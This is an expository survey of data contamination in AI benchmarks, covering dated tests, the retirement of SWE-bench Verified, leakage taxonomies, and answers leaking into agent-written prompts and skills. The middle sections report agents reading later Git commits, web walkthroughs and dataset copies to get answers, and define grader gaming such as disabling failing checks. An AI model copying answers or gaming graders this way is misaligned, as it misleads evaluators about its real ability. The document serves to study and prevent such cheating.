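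The drop after the cutoff could also mean that contest problems had become harder, but testing a second model with a later cutoff can settle this. Suppose model A's training data ends in August, and it solves 60% of the summer problems and 40% of the autumn ones. Model B's data ends in December. If B solves 60% of both, the autumn problems were no harder, and A had probably benefited from seeing the summer ones. If B also falls to 40%, the autumn problems were harder.

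A dated test needs a steady supply of new problems, and LiveCodeBench has stopped adding them. According to systems-analysis.ru, its latest public release in July 2026 was still version 6, with 1,055 problems that end in April 2025. Any model trained on data from after that month may have seen all of them, so LiveCodeBench is now an ordinary public test for current models. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* leaderboard with 90.52%. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because the scores have saturated.

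LiveBench covers more subjects and replaces old questions. White and colleagues started with 18 tasks in six categories, including mathematics, programming and data analysis. They turn recent material into questions that a program can grade. For example, they insert typos into the abstract of a new scientific paper for the model to correct, or shuffle the sentences of a new film's plot for it to reorder. Each month they replace about a sixth of the questions and keep the new ones private for a month. In late 2024 the best of 40 models, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 64.7%. LiveBench is still in use. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of record scores, analyzes its results for 58 models on 21 datasets in seven categories.

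A question drawn from new material may not be new to every model. Some of the original mathematics questions came from contests up to 11 months old, although White and colleagues changed their wording and the order of the answers. They also replace the easiest tasks first, so the test gets harder as models improve, and scores from different years can't be compared. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models Under Data Contamination*, found no standard criteria for judging the quality of changing tests like this one.

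### Changing the names and numbers

Authors can also produce new questions from old ones. One GSM8K problem has James write a three-page letter to two friends twice a week and asks how many pages that makes in a year. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624. If a program replaces the numbers with variables, the answer becomes

pages per year = 52 × (pages per letter) × (friends) × (letters per week to each friend)

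With five pages and three friends, the answer is 1,560, so a model that has memorized "624" will get it wrong. Jacovi and colleagues suggest generating one version for each round of testing, giving it to every model in the round, and never using it again.

Some models do worse on such versions. According to Angulo and colleagues, GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 study by Mirzadeh and colleagues, found that models with high scores on grade-school problems often fail when someone renames the people, changes the numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. Schaeffer and colleagues saw the same with altered MATH problems.

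A lower score on a rewritten test may also have a cause other than contamination. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, and an irrelevant clause ("one friend lives 40 miles away") tests whether the model can ignore distractions, which the original did not. Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing the changes before testing, using only changes that keep the tested skill the same, and reporting both scores with their margins of error. An evaluator can also generate many versions with numbers of similar size. If the model has no advantage on the published version, its score on that version should fall within the range of its scores on the others.

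Regenerated questions do not show whether a model can solve a different kind of problem. A model that has learned to multiply the four numbers in the letter problem will solve every version of it. Zhang and colleagues wrote GSM1k by hand partly for this reason.

### OpenAI drops SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks for coding agents, taken from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets a report of a real bug and the project's code from before the fix, and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and removed those with unfair tests. It became a standard measure of progress, but in February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures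 frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI gave two reasons, and the first was that many tests reject correct solutions. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the original fix that other correct solutions would not share. One such test imports a function called get_annotation, which the bug report never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the task description.

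The other reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, and all three reproduced parts of the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected line of code when given only a task's ID. GPT-5.2 reconstructed a fix from part of the bug report. This is weaker evidence because the report nearly states the fix when it says that the program should not query the database if the username is missing. But GPT-5.2 also added the original fix's check for a missing password, which is stronger evidence because the report does not mention it.

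These examples prove that the models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model could recite or how much this raised its score. GPT-5 could also see the correct fix while it asked the questions. OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

The two problems make each other worse. If a test requires a function name that the task description doesn't mention, a model that remembers the original fix can pass, while one that has never seen it will probably fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning mentioned that a parameter called edit_only had been introduced around Django 4.1. The tests required that parameter, but the task description did not. About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. If a model that had not seen the fixes failed them all, it could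 score at most 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so further gains would have come largely from tasks that reward memory.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a temporary replacement. OpenAI's search found some contamination in that benchmark too, but less of it, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

### Five types of contamination

SWE-bench Verified has more than one route for answers to get in. A model can train on the benchmark's own file, on the original fix in the project's code, or on release notes that describe the change. In August 2026, Angulo and colleagues proposed a taxonomy that sorts such routes by the control they defeat:

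- **Direct:** the test item itself is in the training data, whether word for word, paraphrased or translated.
- **Derivative:** the training data contains the documents from which the authors wrote the item. They give the example of a private test in clinical genetics based on published case reports.
- **Temporal:** the training data contains the outcome that the item asks the model to predict, such as the later discovery of the gene that causes a disease.
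- **Distributional:** the items are new, but the model has practiced so much on others like them that it can skip the reasoning they are meant to test.
- **Acquired:** the model finds the answer during the test, for example by searching the web.

These routes count as contamination only if they let a model answer without using the skill being tested. A doctor's assistant is supposed to know published case reports, so having read them would invalidate a test of reasoning about unfamiliar cases but not a test of medical knowledge.

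The table compares the controls by the routes they leave open.

| Control | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Canary string | Training on marked files, if the developer filters for the code | Copies without the code; developers who don't filter |
| Password-protected file | Automatic collection of the test from the web | Unprotected copies; deliberate training on the test |
| Answers on a server | Copying of the official answers | New answers to the public questions; tuning to repeated scores |
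| Fully private test | Copying of questions and answers from the web | Questions sent to a provider that trains on them; source documents; known outcomes; practice on similar items |
| Provider's promise not to train on inputs | Leaks through the evaluation itself | Copies from anywhere else; a broken promise |
| Items written after the cutoff | Training on the items or on news of the outcome | Older source documents; familiar types of question; models trained later |
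| New names and numbers | Recitation of memorized answers | Memorized methods; practice on the same templates |

Angulo and colleagues claim that a private test set prevents only direct contamination, the first of their five routes. This is partly true by definition, because they classify exposure as direct rather than derivative if keeping the test private would have prevented it. The claim holds for derivative and temporal contamination, since a hospital can keep its questions private but can't remove published case reports or discoveries from the web.

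The claim also holds for distributional contamination when part of the benchmark is public. In the MuSR experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, training on one half of the test also raised the score on the other half, and would have done so even if that other half had been private. If the whole benchmark is private, including its format, developers can imitate only public tests that happen to resemble it, so privacy gives some protection.

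Angulo and colleagues overstate the case for acquired contamination. An agent can't find a test on the web if nobody has posted it, and they themselves write that a private set is compromised once it can be reached online. Privacy doesn't help when the answer is in a public source document or in the files that the agent uses during the test. It prevents even direct contamination only as long as no provider trains on the questions it receives.

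They are also too optimistic about regeneration, which they list as a remedy for distributional contamination provided that the program that generates the items is public. A developer can run a public program to produce millions of training examples with exactly the pattern of the test. *MedPhysBench* uses a secret key to hide the numbers in its test items, but a model can still practice on the public development set.

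Cutoff dates are uncertain because outsiders can't verify them and training after the main pretraining phase can add newer text. Angulo and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which reformatting the questions alone could create or remove the drop in scores after the cutoff.

### How much developers disclose

Angulo and colleagues propose that everyone who publishes a score state for each of the five types whether they controlled for it, with "unknown" as an acceptable answer. To find out how much people already disclose, they had two outside coders read 41 documents and kept 38: 12 system cards (developers' reports on new models), 19 benchmark papers and seven third-party reports. The coders looked at the first capability score in each document's text and recorded whether the document fully reported, partly reported or did not mention a control for each type.

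| Type | Fully reported | Mentioned at all | Coders agreed | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5% | 21% | 69% | 0.33 |
| Derivative | 0% | 11% | 79% | 0.00 |
| Temporal | 8% | 16% | 83% | 0.31 |
| Distributional | 8% | 11% | 79% | 0.00 |
| Acquired | 5% | 38% | 55% | 0.24 |

No document covered all five types. The 5% for direct contamination represents two documents, both benchmark papers. The 5% for acquired contamination represents one of the 21 documents in which the model could reach outside information. None of the system cards mentioned a control for direct contamination of the score that the coders checked. They may well describe one for another benchmark, since a system card can report dozens of scores and the coders looked at only one. The audit therefore measures what a reader learns about a typical score and is weak evidence of what developers do internally.

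The last two columns, which cover 29 documents, show how far the coders agreed. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The weighted version gives partial credit when the coders are one step apart. The audit asked eight questions in all, including some about the model's tools and settings. Across all eight, average agreement was 0.759 and chance agreement was 0.693, which gives a kappa of about 0.21. When one coder recoded five documents, the kappa between the two attempts was 0.84.

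The zeros in the table are less alarming than they look, because both coders recorded "not mentioned" for almost every document and would have agreed most of the time by chance. The results show that the coders could recognize when a control was absent, but too few documents described a control to test whether they could identify one.

The coders disagreed substantively about acquired contamination. Ten of their 18 disagreements about this type were over whether the question applied at all, that is, whether the model had any way to reach outside information during the test. One author, who had coded nothing but knew the hypotheses, settled all disputed entries. Depending on how the entries for acquired contamination are settled, the share of full reports could be anywhere from 0% to 45%.

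## Agents that find the answers during the test, from 2025

Removing test items from the training data does not help if an agent can look up the answers during the test. A benchmark written after a model's training cutoff cannot be in its weights, but an agent with web search can find the questions and answers once someone posts them online. An agent with a shell may also find an answer in the files that come with the task. Angulo and colleagues call this acquired contamination.

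In December 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US government, published examples from CAISI's test logs. They distinguish solution contamination, in which an agent finds information that improperly reveals the solution, from grader gaming, in which it passes without doing the task, for example by disabling a failing check. CAISI does not try to determine whether a model knew it was breaking a rule, because a copied answer makes the score misleading either way.

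### Answers left in the test environment

The bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Verified come with the project's Git history, which records changes to the code as a series of commits. In some tasks this history included commits made after the bug report, so an agent could read how human programmers had fixed the bug. The benchmark's maintainers had written code to remove these later commits, but it missed some, and they corrected the code after users caught agents reading them. The maintainers believed that this had affected only a tiny fraction of runs, but they had searched the old logs only quickly and had no automatic way to check the rest.

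CAISI found in its own logs that Claude Opus 4 had read later commits, but never the one that fixed the bug it was working on. CAISI had also allowed internet access so that agents could install packages. In two of 498 tasks, OpenAI's o3 used that access to read a newer version of the library and see how someone else had solved the problem.

Task files can also contain answers. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking challenges in which the agent must find a secret string called a flag, and CAISI reported that agents had found one flag in a configuration file. Human competitors had also posted walkthroughs of many challenges online, and CAISI found three successful runs by GPT-5 and one by o3 that relied on them. According to Hamin and Edelman, at least 0.3% of the Cybench logs and 0.1% of the SWE-bench Verified logs contained a success due to solution contamination. These rates are for models released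 up to mid-2025, and only the newer, more capable ones succeeded in this way.

Error messages can also reveal answers. Canedo (2026), in *Self-Reflective APIs*, tested whether agents recover better from a rejected request if the software also sends them a machine-readable correction. In one task, a recipe service rejects a French recipe because it contains coconut milk. The comparison group was supposed to get only a plain-English description of the problem, but in an early version of the experiment the messages also named the right replacement, and this group did about as well as the group that got corrections. Rewriting the messages did not widen the gap as much as expected, because the task instructions included notes on what a successful agent should do, such as replace the coconut milk with milk or cream.

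With both leaks fixed, agents based on two Claude models succeeded 37 to 40 percentage points more often when they got the corrections. The leaks had hidden a real difference by helping the comparison group. Canedo now runs a script before each experiment that searches everything the model can read for the accepted fixes and a list of likely paraphrases. However, if the real service sends messages that name the fix, an agent should see them in a test of how well it uses that service.

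### Copies of the test on the web

Many benchmarks are available on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets and models. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) measured how often three search agents from the company Perplexity found copies of benchmarks there. The benchmarks were Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has 2,500 questions written by experts; GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions; and SimpleQA, which has short factual questions. The agents retrieved a copy of the test for about 3.4% of the questions in HLE, 1.9–4.2% in GPQA and 1.0–1.2% in SimpleQA. The official copies of HLE and GPQA are open only to users who request access, but other people had uploaded unrestricted copies, some with the canary string removed. In one log, an agent worked out an answer, saw that the dataset had a different one, and submitted the dataset's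 answer.

On HLE, one agent scored more than 10 points higher on the contaminated questions than on the others, and another scored 20 points higher, but the contaminated questions might have been easier. To check this, Han and colleagues reran the same questions with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, it estimates m − a in the formula a + c(m − a), and with c = 0.034 the leak added about half a point to the HLE score. At the time, o3 led the smaller o4-mini by 2.2 points on HLE.

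The true effect could be larger, because the check only looked for web addresses that contained "huggingface" and the name of the test, so it missed copies on other sites. It could also produce false alarms, since "hle" occurs in words such as "athlete". When Han and colleagues limited the search to pages published before each test's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell, which suggests that later pages had helped. Those pages may have contained copies of the test or just useful new information. Date filters also let some later pages through, and *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) concludes that such filters are not enough for a credible test on past events.

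### Three levels of search-time contamination

An agent that finds a benchmark's page has not necessarily seen the answer. In June 2026, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, proposed three levels:

- **Benchmark metadata leakage:** the search results include addresses that point to the benchmark or to sites that often host such questions. The agent has not opened the pages yet.
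- **Question-context leakage:** the agent opens a page with the question or the passage it was based on, but without the answer.
- **Explicit answer leakage:** the page contains both the question and its answer.

They detect the first level by matching patterns in web addresses. For the second, they find the longest stretch of text that the page shares with the question and divide its length by the length of the question. A language model then judges whether the page gives the answer. On one test, it caught 83.3% of the cases that people had identified and raised no false alarms.

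Wang and colleagues ran Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba, on six medical tests. It retrieved explicit answers for 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, an older test based on Indian entrance exams, for 8% in the medical part of MMLU, and for 1–3% in the other four. To estimate how much each level helped, they modeled the chance that the agent first reaches the correct answer at turn t:

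h(t) = h₀(t) · exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃)

Here h₀(t) is the chance without leakage, and each x changes from 0 to 1 once the agent has encountered that level of leakage. For explicit answers, exp(β₃) ranged from 2.2 to 8.9, so an agent that had seen the answer was two to nine times as likely to reach the correct answer on any given turn. For metadata, the factor was below 1 on five of the six tests. Perhaps agents come across benchmark pages mainly during long searches on hard questions.

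Wang and colleagues report that contamination can inflate performance by up to 4%, but the evidence for this is weak. The figure appears to come from 149 biomedical questions in HLE, on which the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% where it encountered no leakage. The comparison assumes that the questions with and without leakage were equally hard. By the same method, leakage would have lowered the MedMCQA score by about three points, which is implausible. The agent retrieved explicit answers for only three of the 149 HLE questions, so the detected answers could have added at most two points. On MedMCQA, excluding the questions with retrieved answers lowers the score by about 2.5 points, though this also assumes equal difficulty.

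Wang and colleagues also tested commercial agents on 100 questions from MedQA, a test based on US medical licensing exams. For 60 of them, Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer, but it scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaks could have raised its score only slightly. Another agent, Valyu, had no leaks on these questions, perhaps because it seems to search curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical research. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, its leakage rate was 78%.

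### Scores with and without the leaks

Running the leaked questions again without access to the answers avoids the assumption of equal difficulty. In October 2026, *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) did this for five agents on BrowseComp, a test of 1,266 questions that require long web searches. It counted a run as leaked if the agent's searches or page requests targeted benchmark material and a language model confirmed that the content closely matched the question. Its safeguards block pages that host benchmarks, remove benchmark names from searches and results, and restrict access to local files.

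| Agent | Leaked runs | Accuracy on leaked questions, before and after safeguards | Accuracy on whole test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8%, 51.9% | 71.3%, 70.8% |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0%, 76.2% | 64.2%, 64.1% |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6%, 46.5% | 63.4%, 58.3% |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1%, 62.2% | 68.6%, 65.9% |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9%, 75.4% | 70.2%, 69.6% |

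The drops follow the formula from the first section. For Agents-A1, c(m − a) is 0.112 × (91.6 − 46.5), or 5.1 points. The drop for Apodex-mini is two questions, which could easily be chance.

With the safeguards on, Agents-A1 answered 46.5% of the leaked questions correctly. It had answered about 60% of the other questions correctly in the original run, so the leaked questions were harder for it. They were easier for Apodex-mini and BigBang-V1. Comparing leaked questions with the rest can therefore overstate or understate the effect of a leak.

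The safeguards also changed the ranking. Pang and colleagues built an agent, Glasseeker-9B, that scored 61.6% with the safeguards on, below Agents-A1's original score but above its corrected one. They had an obvious interest in this comparison but report no leakage rate for Glasseeker-9B.

### Agents that already know the answer

Blocking every copy of a test doesn't remove the facts a model learned in training. Without web search or files, GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of the BrowseComp questions in Pang and colleagues' test. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found that MiniMax M2.5, also without tools, answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions in at least one of four attempts. An agent that can guess the answer may use the web only to confirm it. The same paper traced agents' search queries and found that more than half were based on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than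 in a retrieved page.

The researchers then had six models search a fixed library of documents from which they had removed everything that supported the correct answers. Without search, the models answered an average of 26.1% of questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. With this library, the average fell to 6.2%. The researchers take this as evidence that agents depend on search to confirm answers they already have. But the library still contained documents chosen to be misleading, and it may be sensible for an agent to drop a guess when it finds no support for it.

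The new benchmark has 335 human-written questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With web search, 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, 14 to 36 points lower than on BrowseComp. People solved about the same share of both tests (31% and 30%), so the new questions were probably not much harder to research. Missing knowledge may not explain the whole drop, because some agents may have found BrowseComp answers online.

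A BrowseComp score measures both knowledge and search skill, because a model can answer from memory. This is not contamination if the model learned the facts from ordinary sources. As with LiveCodeBench, the 90-day rule separates knowledge from search skill only until newer models come out.

### Controls and their costs

Evaluators can remove answers from the test environment before the agent starts. Epoch AI deletes all Git history after the date of the bug report and runs SWE-bench Verified without network access. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, deletes the entire history and restores it only for scoring. Deleting everything removes later commits that a date cutoff might miss, but it also removes the earlier history, which programmers use to find out when and why a bug appeared. Cursor's agents can reach only package registries, the sites from which programmers install software. Under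 Cursor's restrictions, Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Some of that drop may come from losing legitimate help rather than leaked answers.

Cutting off the network stops web searches, but evaluators must then install everything a task needs in advance. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* adopts this restriction for coding tests. For hacking tests, CAISI allows package installation and a list of approved sites, because it had seen agents consult software documentation and a public database of factored numbers, as a human expert would. Package registries can leak answers because they also offer the newer version of a library, which already contains the bug fix.

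El Lahib and colleagues recommend testing web search on frozen, time-stamped copies of the web, which let every agent search the same pages. A frozen copy cannot test whether an agent finds current information, and it may leave out pages that a good searcher would have used. A copy made after the test's release can also contain the answers.

Blocking selected sites keeps the rest of the live web available. But Hugging Face and GitHub also host documentation and original data, so blocking them may remove the best source for a legitimate question. Agents can also still find copies of test material on unblocked sites. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the agent found the answer on Chegg, a homework help site. Han and colleagues therefore recommend using several filters and searching the retrieved text for exact test questions.

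Evaluators can also read the transcripts, which record the agent's actions and what it retrieved. This reveals ways of finding answers that filters miss, but people can't read thousands of long transcripts. CAISI uses several language models as reviewers. Each rates its confidence that the agent cheated from 1 to 10, and CAISI reports cases with an average of at least 5. The reviewers became more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solutions, but they can still miss cases. People checked every success that CAISI reported as cheating. Publishing transcripts lets outsiders check them too, but puts more questions and answers online.

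Isolation itself can fail, so evaluators should review transcripts even from tests without network access.

### Reporting contamination for each run

Unlike contamination of the weights, which stays with a model wherever it is tested, search-time contamination can vary between runs because it depends on the search tool, the blocked sites, the date and the path the agent takes. In Han and colleagues' experiments, agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, perhaps because their search tools could not read the site's dataset previews. The researchers also asked for several copies of HLE to be removed or restricted, so the same agent might find fewer answers today.

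Evaluators therefore need to report each score with the run's date, tools, network rules and blocked sites, how they checked the transcripts, and how many leaks they found. Without these details, two scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and noticed the difference only when it read their transcripts.

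Evaluators also need to say how they scored the leaked runs, because the scoring method can change the result more than the leak itself. Agents-A1 originally scored 63.4%. Counting its leaked runs as failures would give 53.1%, which is too harsh because it could have solved some of those questions without the leaked answers. Leaving those runs out would give 59.8%, which is too generous because their questions were harder than average. Running them again with the safeguards on gave 58.3%.

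## How training answers get into what agents write, from 2023

An agent can also have answers before the test begins because another program has put them in its instructions. Since 2023, researchers have used language models to write prompts, memories, skills and harness code for other models, or for the same model to use later. The authoring agent writes one of these artifacts from training tasks, often with access to their correct answers. The using agent then attempts the test tasks with that artifact.

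In the taxonomy by Angulo and colleagues, an answer that arrives this way falls between direct contamination, where the model trained on the test item, and acquired contamination, where the agent finds the answer while working. The answer is not in the model's weights, and the agent being tested does not look it up during the test, so searching the pretraining data will not find it and cutting off network access will not stop it. To detect it, an evaluator has to know what the authoring agent read and wrote.

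### From one-line prompts to whole harnesses

The first of these artifacts were short. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) describes OPRO, a method in which one language model proposes instructions and another tries them out. At each step the first model reads the 20 best instructions so far, with their accuracy on the training examples, and three training examples with their answers. It then writes eight new instructions, which the program scores on the training examples and adds to the list. The search used about 260 training problems from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. With Google's PaLM 2-L model it found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which scored 80.2% on the test set, compared with 71.8% for the widely used "Let's think step by step". The paper lists whichever instruction did best on the test set, which slightly inflates the reported score,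 but luck on 1,319 test problems is very unlikely to explain a lead of eight points.

On a collection of harder tasks, with about 50 training examples each, training accuracy was often 5 to 20 points above test accuracy. This gap could arise without copying, because a full run tries 1,600 instructions. If their errors were independent, luck alone would raise the best training score by about 20 points. Still, some instructions contained possible copies. One task asks for the funniest alteration of a film or band name, and one instruction for it gives "Schindler's Lost" as an example. The model that wrote it may have taken the example from a training item or made it up.

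DSPy, a toolkit from the same year, deliberately puts solved examples into the prompt. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of its optimizers, MIPROv2, which searches for the best combination of instructions and demonstrations. Demonstrations are worked examples, so the finished prompt contains training labels. GEPA, another optimizer available in DSPy, also reads execution traces, the records of a model's reasoning and tool calls, and revises the prompt to correct the errors it finds.

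*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) gives a model a memory of notes, which it carries from one test question to the next and revises in light of earlier questions and its own answers. The model never sees the correct answers, so it must judge for itself which solutions to keep. In the Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers to make 24, GPT-4o solved 10% of 100 puzzles without the memory and 99% with it. With similar instructions but an empty memory, it solved 19%. GPT-4o improved with the memory because it wrote a short program early on that tries every combination, and it kept reusing that program. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic by hand and improved only from 12% to 14%.

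ACE, built by Zhang and colleagues, divides the work among three roles. A Generator attempts a task, a Reflector draws lessons from the attempt, and a Curator adds them to a "playbook" of short entries. Each entry has counts of how often it has helped and misled the Generator. In offline mode, ACE writes the playbook from the training set and is then tested. In online mode, it works through the test set itself and learns from each item after answering it. It can do this with or without the correct answers. Without them, it relies on signals such as whether its code ran.

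The playbook is long by design. Zhang and colleagues found that a model that had to rewrite its whole memory at every step cut it from 18,282 tokens to 122 in a single step. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved with no memory. In *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), the system also evolves skills for building such notes, and an agent uses those skills to learn from training runs. The resulting notes range from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens.

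In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent, Claude Code, write entire harnesses as Python programs. The agent could read the code, scores and execution traces of every earlier version, and in one run it opened a median of 82 files before each proposal. In text classification, the best harness reached 56.7% on the search set (the tasks whose scores guide the revisions) when the agent could read the traces, and 41.3% when it had only code and scores. But an agent that reads the traces also sees the tasks and whatever the runs revealed about the answers.

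For classification and mathematics, Lee and colleagues kept a separate test set and never showed its results to the agent writing the harnesses. They used 250 search problems to choose a mathematics harness that looks up similar solved problems. On 200 other problems, it raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which had played no part in the search. The gain over an ordinary keyword search for similar problems was 1.3 points.

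For TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the researchers searched for a better harness and reported its score on the same tasks, because they considered the benchmark too small and expensive to divide. With Claude Opus 4.6, the new harness scored 76.4%, against 74.7% for the best harness they had started from. That lead of one or two tasks is weak evidence that the harness would do better on new tasks, since the search had already used the whole benchmark.

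Agents that write skills may have the most direct access to answers. Their training tasks can come with oracle files, which are the test code and reference solutions that define a correct result. The agent writes the skill from these files and from records of earlier attempts.

### Explanations that give away the answer

People and models that have seen an answer tend to reveal it, even when asked only to explain it. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, studied short explanations that people and models had written for answers to test questions. One question was what runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to. The explanation was "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted", so anyone could pick "exhaustion" without reading the question.

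Hase and colleagues measured how often this happens by training a language model to predict the answer from the explanation alone, counting each correct prediction as a leak. Explanations written by people leaked the answer for about 85% of common-sense questions and about 97% of examples from SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. One model that wrote its explanations after choosing an answer leaked that answer for 86% of the common-sense questions.

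These rates include lucky guesses, which are common in SNLI because it has only three possible answers. The automatic check also missed 87 of the 428 leaks that three of the researchers found when they judged 600 examples by hand. A similar check on a skill could miss a comparable share.

Hase and colleagues don't consider a leak a fault, since a good explanation usually points to the answer. But in their study, the reader was answering the same question that the explanation was about. An agent that uses a skill gets different tasks from the ones the skill was written for, so a revealed answer usually doesn't help it.

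### When a copied answer raises a score

Reading the answers to training tasks is ordinary supervised learning. An agent that writes skills may learn from solved tasks, just as a spam filter learns from labeled emails. *SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the problem arises when test answers reach the skill it writes.

A copied training answer raises the test score only if the test shares the item, the value or the pattern with the training data. Otherwise it doesn't help, and it lowers the score if the agent using the skill applies it to a task where it is wrong. For example, if an agent would solve 60% of the test tasks unaided, but a skill leads it to paste a wrong old answer into a tenth of the tasks it would have solved, its score falls to 54%.

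Splitting the tasks therefore protects the measurement. If the training and test tasks have nothing relevant in common, copied answers don't help on the test, and a skill full of them scores low. Auditing the text mainly protects the quality of the artifact, because it removes material that is useless or misleading on new tasks. An audit cannot replace the split. Lee and colleagues audited their TerminalBench-2 harness by reading it and searching it for strings from particular tasks. They argue that overfitting is easier to see in code than in weights, because anyone reading the program can see a list of hard-coded answers.

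Reading the code can reveal copied answers, but not whether choices were tuned to the search set. For combinatorics problems, the mathematics harness fetches 20 similar problems, reduces them to eight and shows the model three. A reader can't tell from the code whether those numbers work well in general or only suit the 250 search problems.

### Seven routes in one spreadsheet task

Suppose a training task comes with a workbook, sales_march.xlsx. The agent must calculate March revenue for the northern region and write it in cell B2 of a sheet called Summary. The reference solution has 48,210 in that cell, and the test code checks for that value. An authoring agent reads all of this and writes a skill for spreadsheet work. The skill is then evaluated on other tasks from the same benchmark, which use other workbooks.

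| Route | What the using agent gets | Would a disjoint test expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Copied total | "Northern revenue is 48,210" | Yes, the number is wrong for other workbooks |
| Hard-coded name | A script that opens sales_march.xlsx and adds up the column "Amt_N" | Yes, unless the test workbooks use the same names |
| Script that generates the known solution | A script that looks like a calculation but always writes 48,210 | Yes, it writes the same number for every workbook |
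| Rule inferred from the oracle files | "Subtract refunds", which the task description does not mention | Only if the rule fails on the test tasks |
| Habit of the whole benchmark | "Write a plain number in B2, because the tests never check formulas" | No, the habit works there too |
| Source derived from a test task | Advice from a tutorial based on the April task, which is in the test | No, unless someone traces the source |
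| Memory carried between test tasks | April's total, saved during one test task and reused in the next | No, the leak is inside the test set |

A text search for "48,210" would find the copied total but could miss the script, which might store the number as 4,821 × 10 or in encoded form. Running the script on a second workbook reveals the stored number. The column name is harder to judge. If the test workbooks are later months of the same report, "Amt_N" will work on all of them. Those results can support a claim that the skill helps this company with its monthly report, but would be misleading as evidence about spreadsheets in general.

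The refund rule could be what the author should learn. If the company does subtract refunds, a new employee would also have to learn this because it isn't in the description, and the rule will still be right next month. But the rule could also reflect a peculiarity of the test code. The rule will improve scores on a disjoint test with the same peculiarity in either case, so an evaluator would need tests written by someone else to tell the difference.

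Habits that suit a whole benchmark can be hard to recognize, even in published code. Before the agent starts work, the TerminalBench-2 harness saves it a few steps by collecting facts about the computer, such as the installed programming languages, and listing the files in a folder called /app. Many of the benchmark's tasks presumably keep their files there, and a search for strings from particular tasks would not flag a name that many tasks share. The author also reports in the notes that, in an earlier run, telling the agent not to clean up "service artifacts" added 18 points. This may be good advice for anyone who sets up a server, or it may reflect how the benchmark checks its results. Holding out some of the 89 tasks would not show which explanation is right, because the held-out tasks would come from the same benchmark.

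*Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of a source derived from a test task. Agents that compete in machine learning contests on Kaggle often learn from the winning solutions to similar contests. Some developers exclude the test contests by name, but this does not exclude later editions. The second AI Mathematical Olympiad prize builds on the first, according to its description, and one of the second contest's gold-medal programs reuses code from the first contest's winner. An agent tested on the first contest could therefore learn part of the winning solution from the second.

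The MLE-InsightBench benchmark has 12 test contests and lets agents learn only from 148 others that the test contests could not have influenced. Notes assembled from those 148 contests raised an agent's normalized score by 123.9% over the same agent without notes, so legitimate sources can help a great deal. Any exposure to winning solutions in pretraining would not alone explain the gain, because the agent used the same underlying model with and without notes.

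Memory creates a similar problem when tasks come in the wrong order. An agent that keeps its notes throughout the test may solve an early contest after a later one that copied from it. Jin and colleagues do not object to agents that learn as they go, provided that each task comes before any task it influenced. ACE's online mode answers each item before learning from it, so an item's own label cannot help with that item, but it could help with a near-duplicate later in the test.

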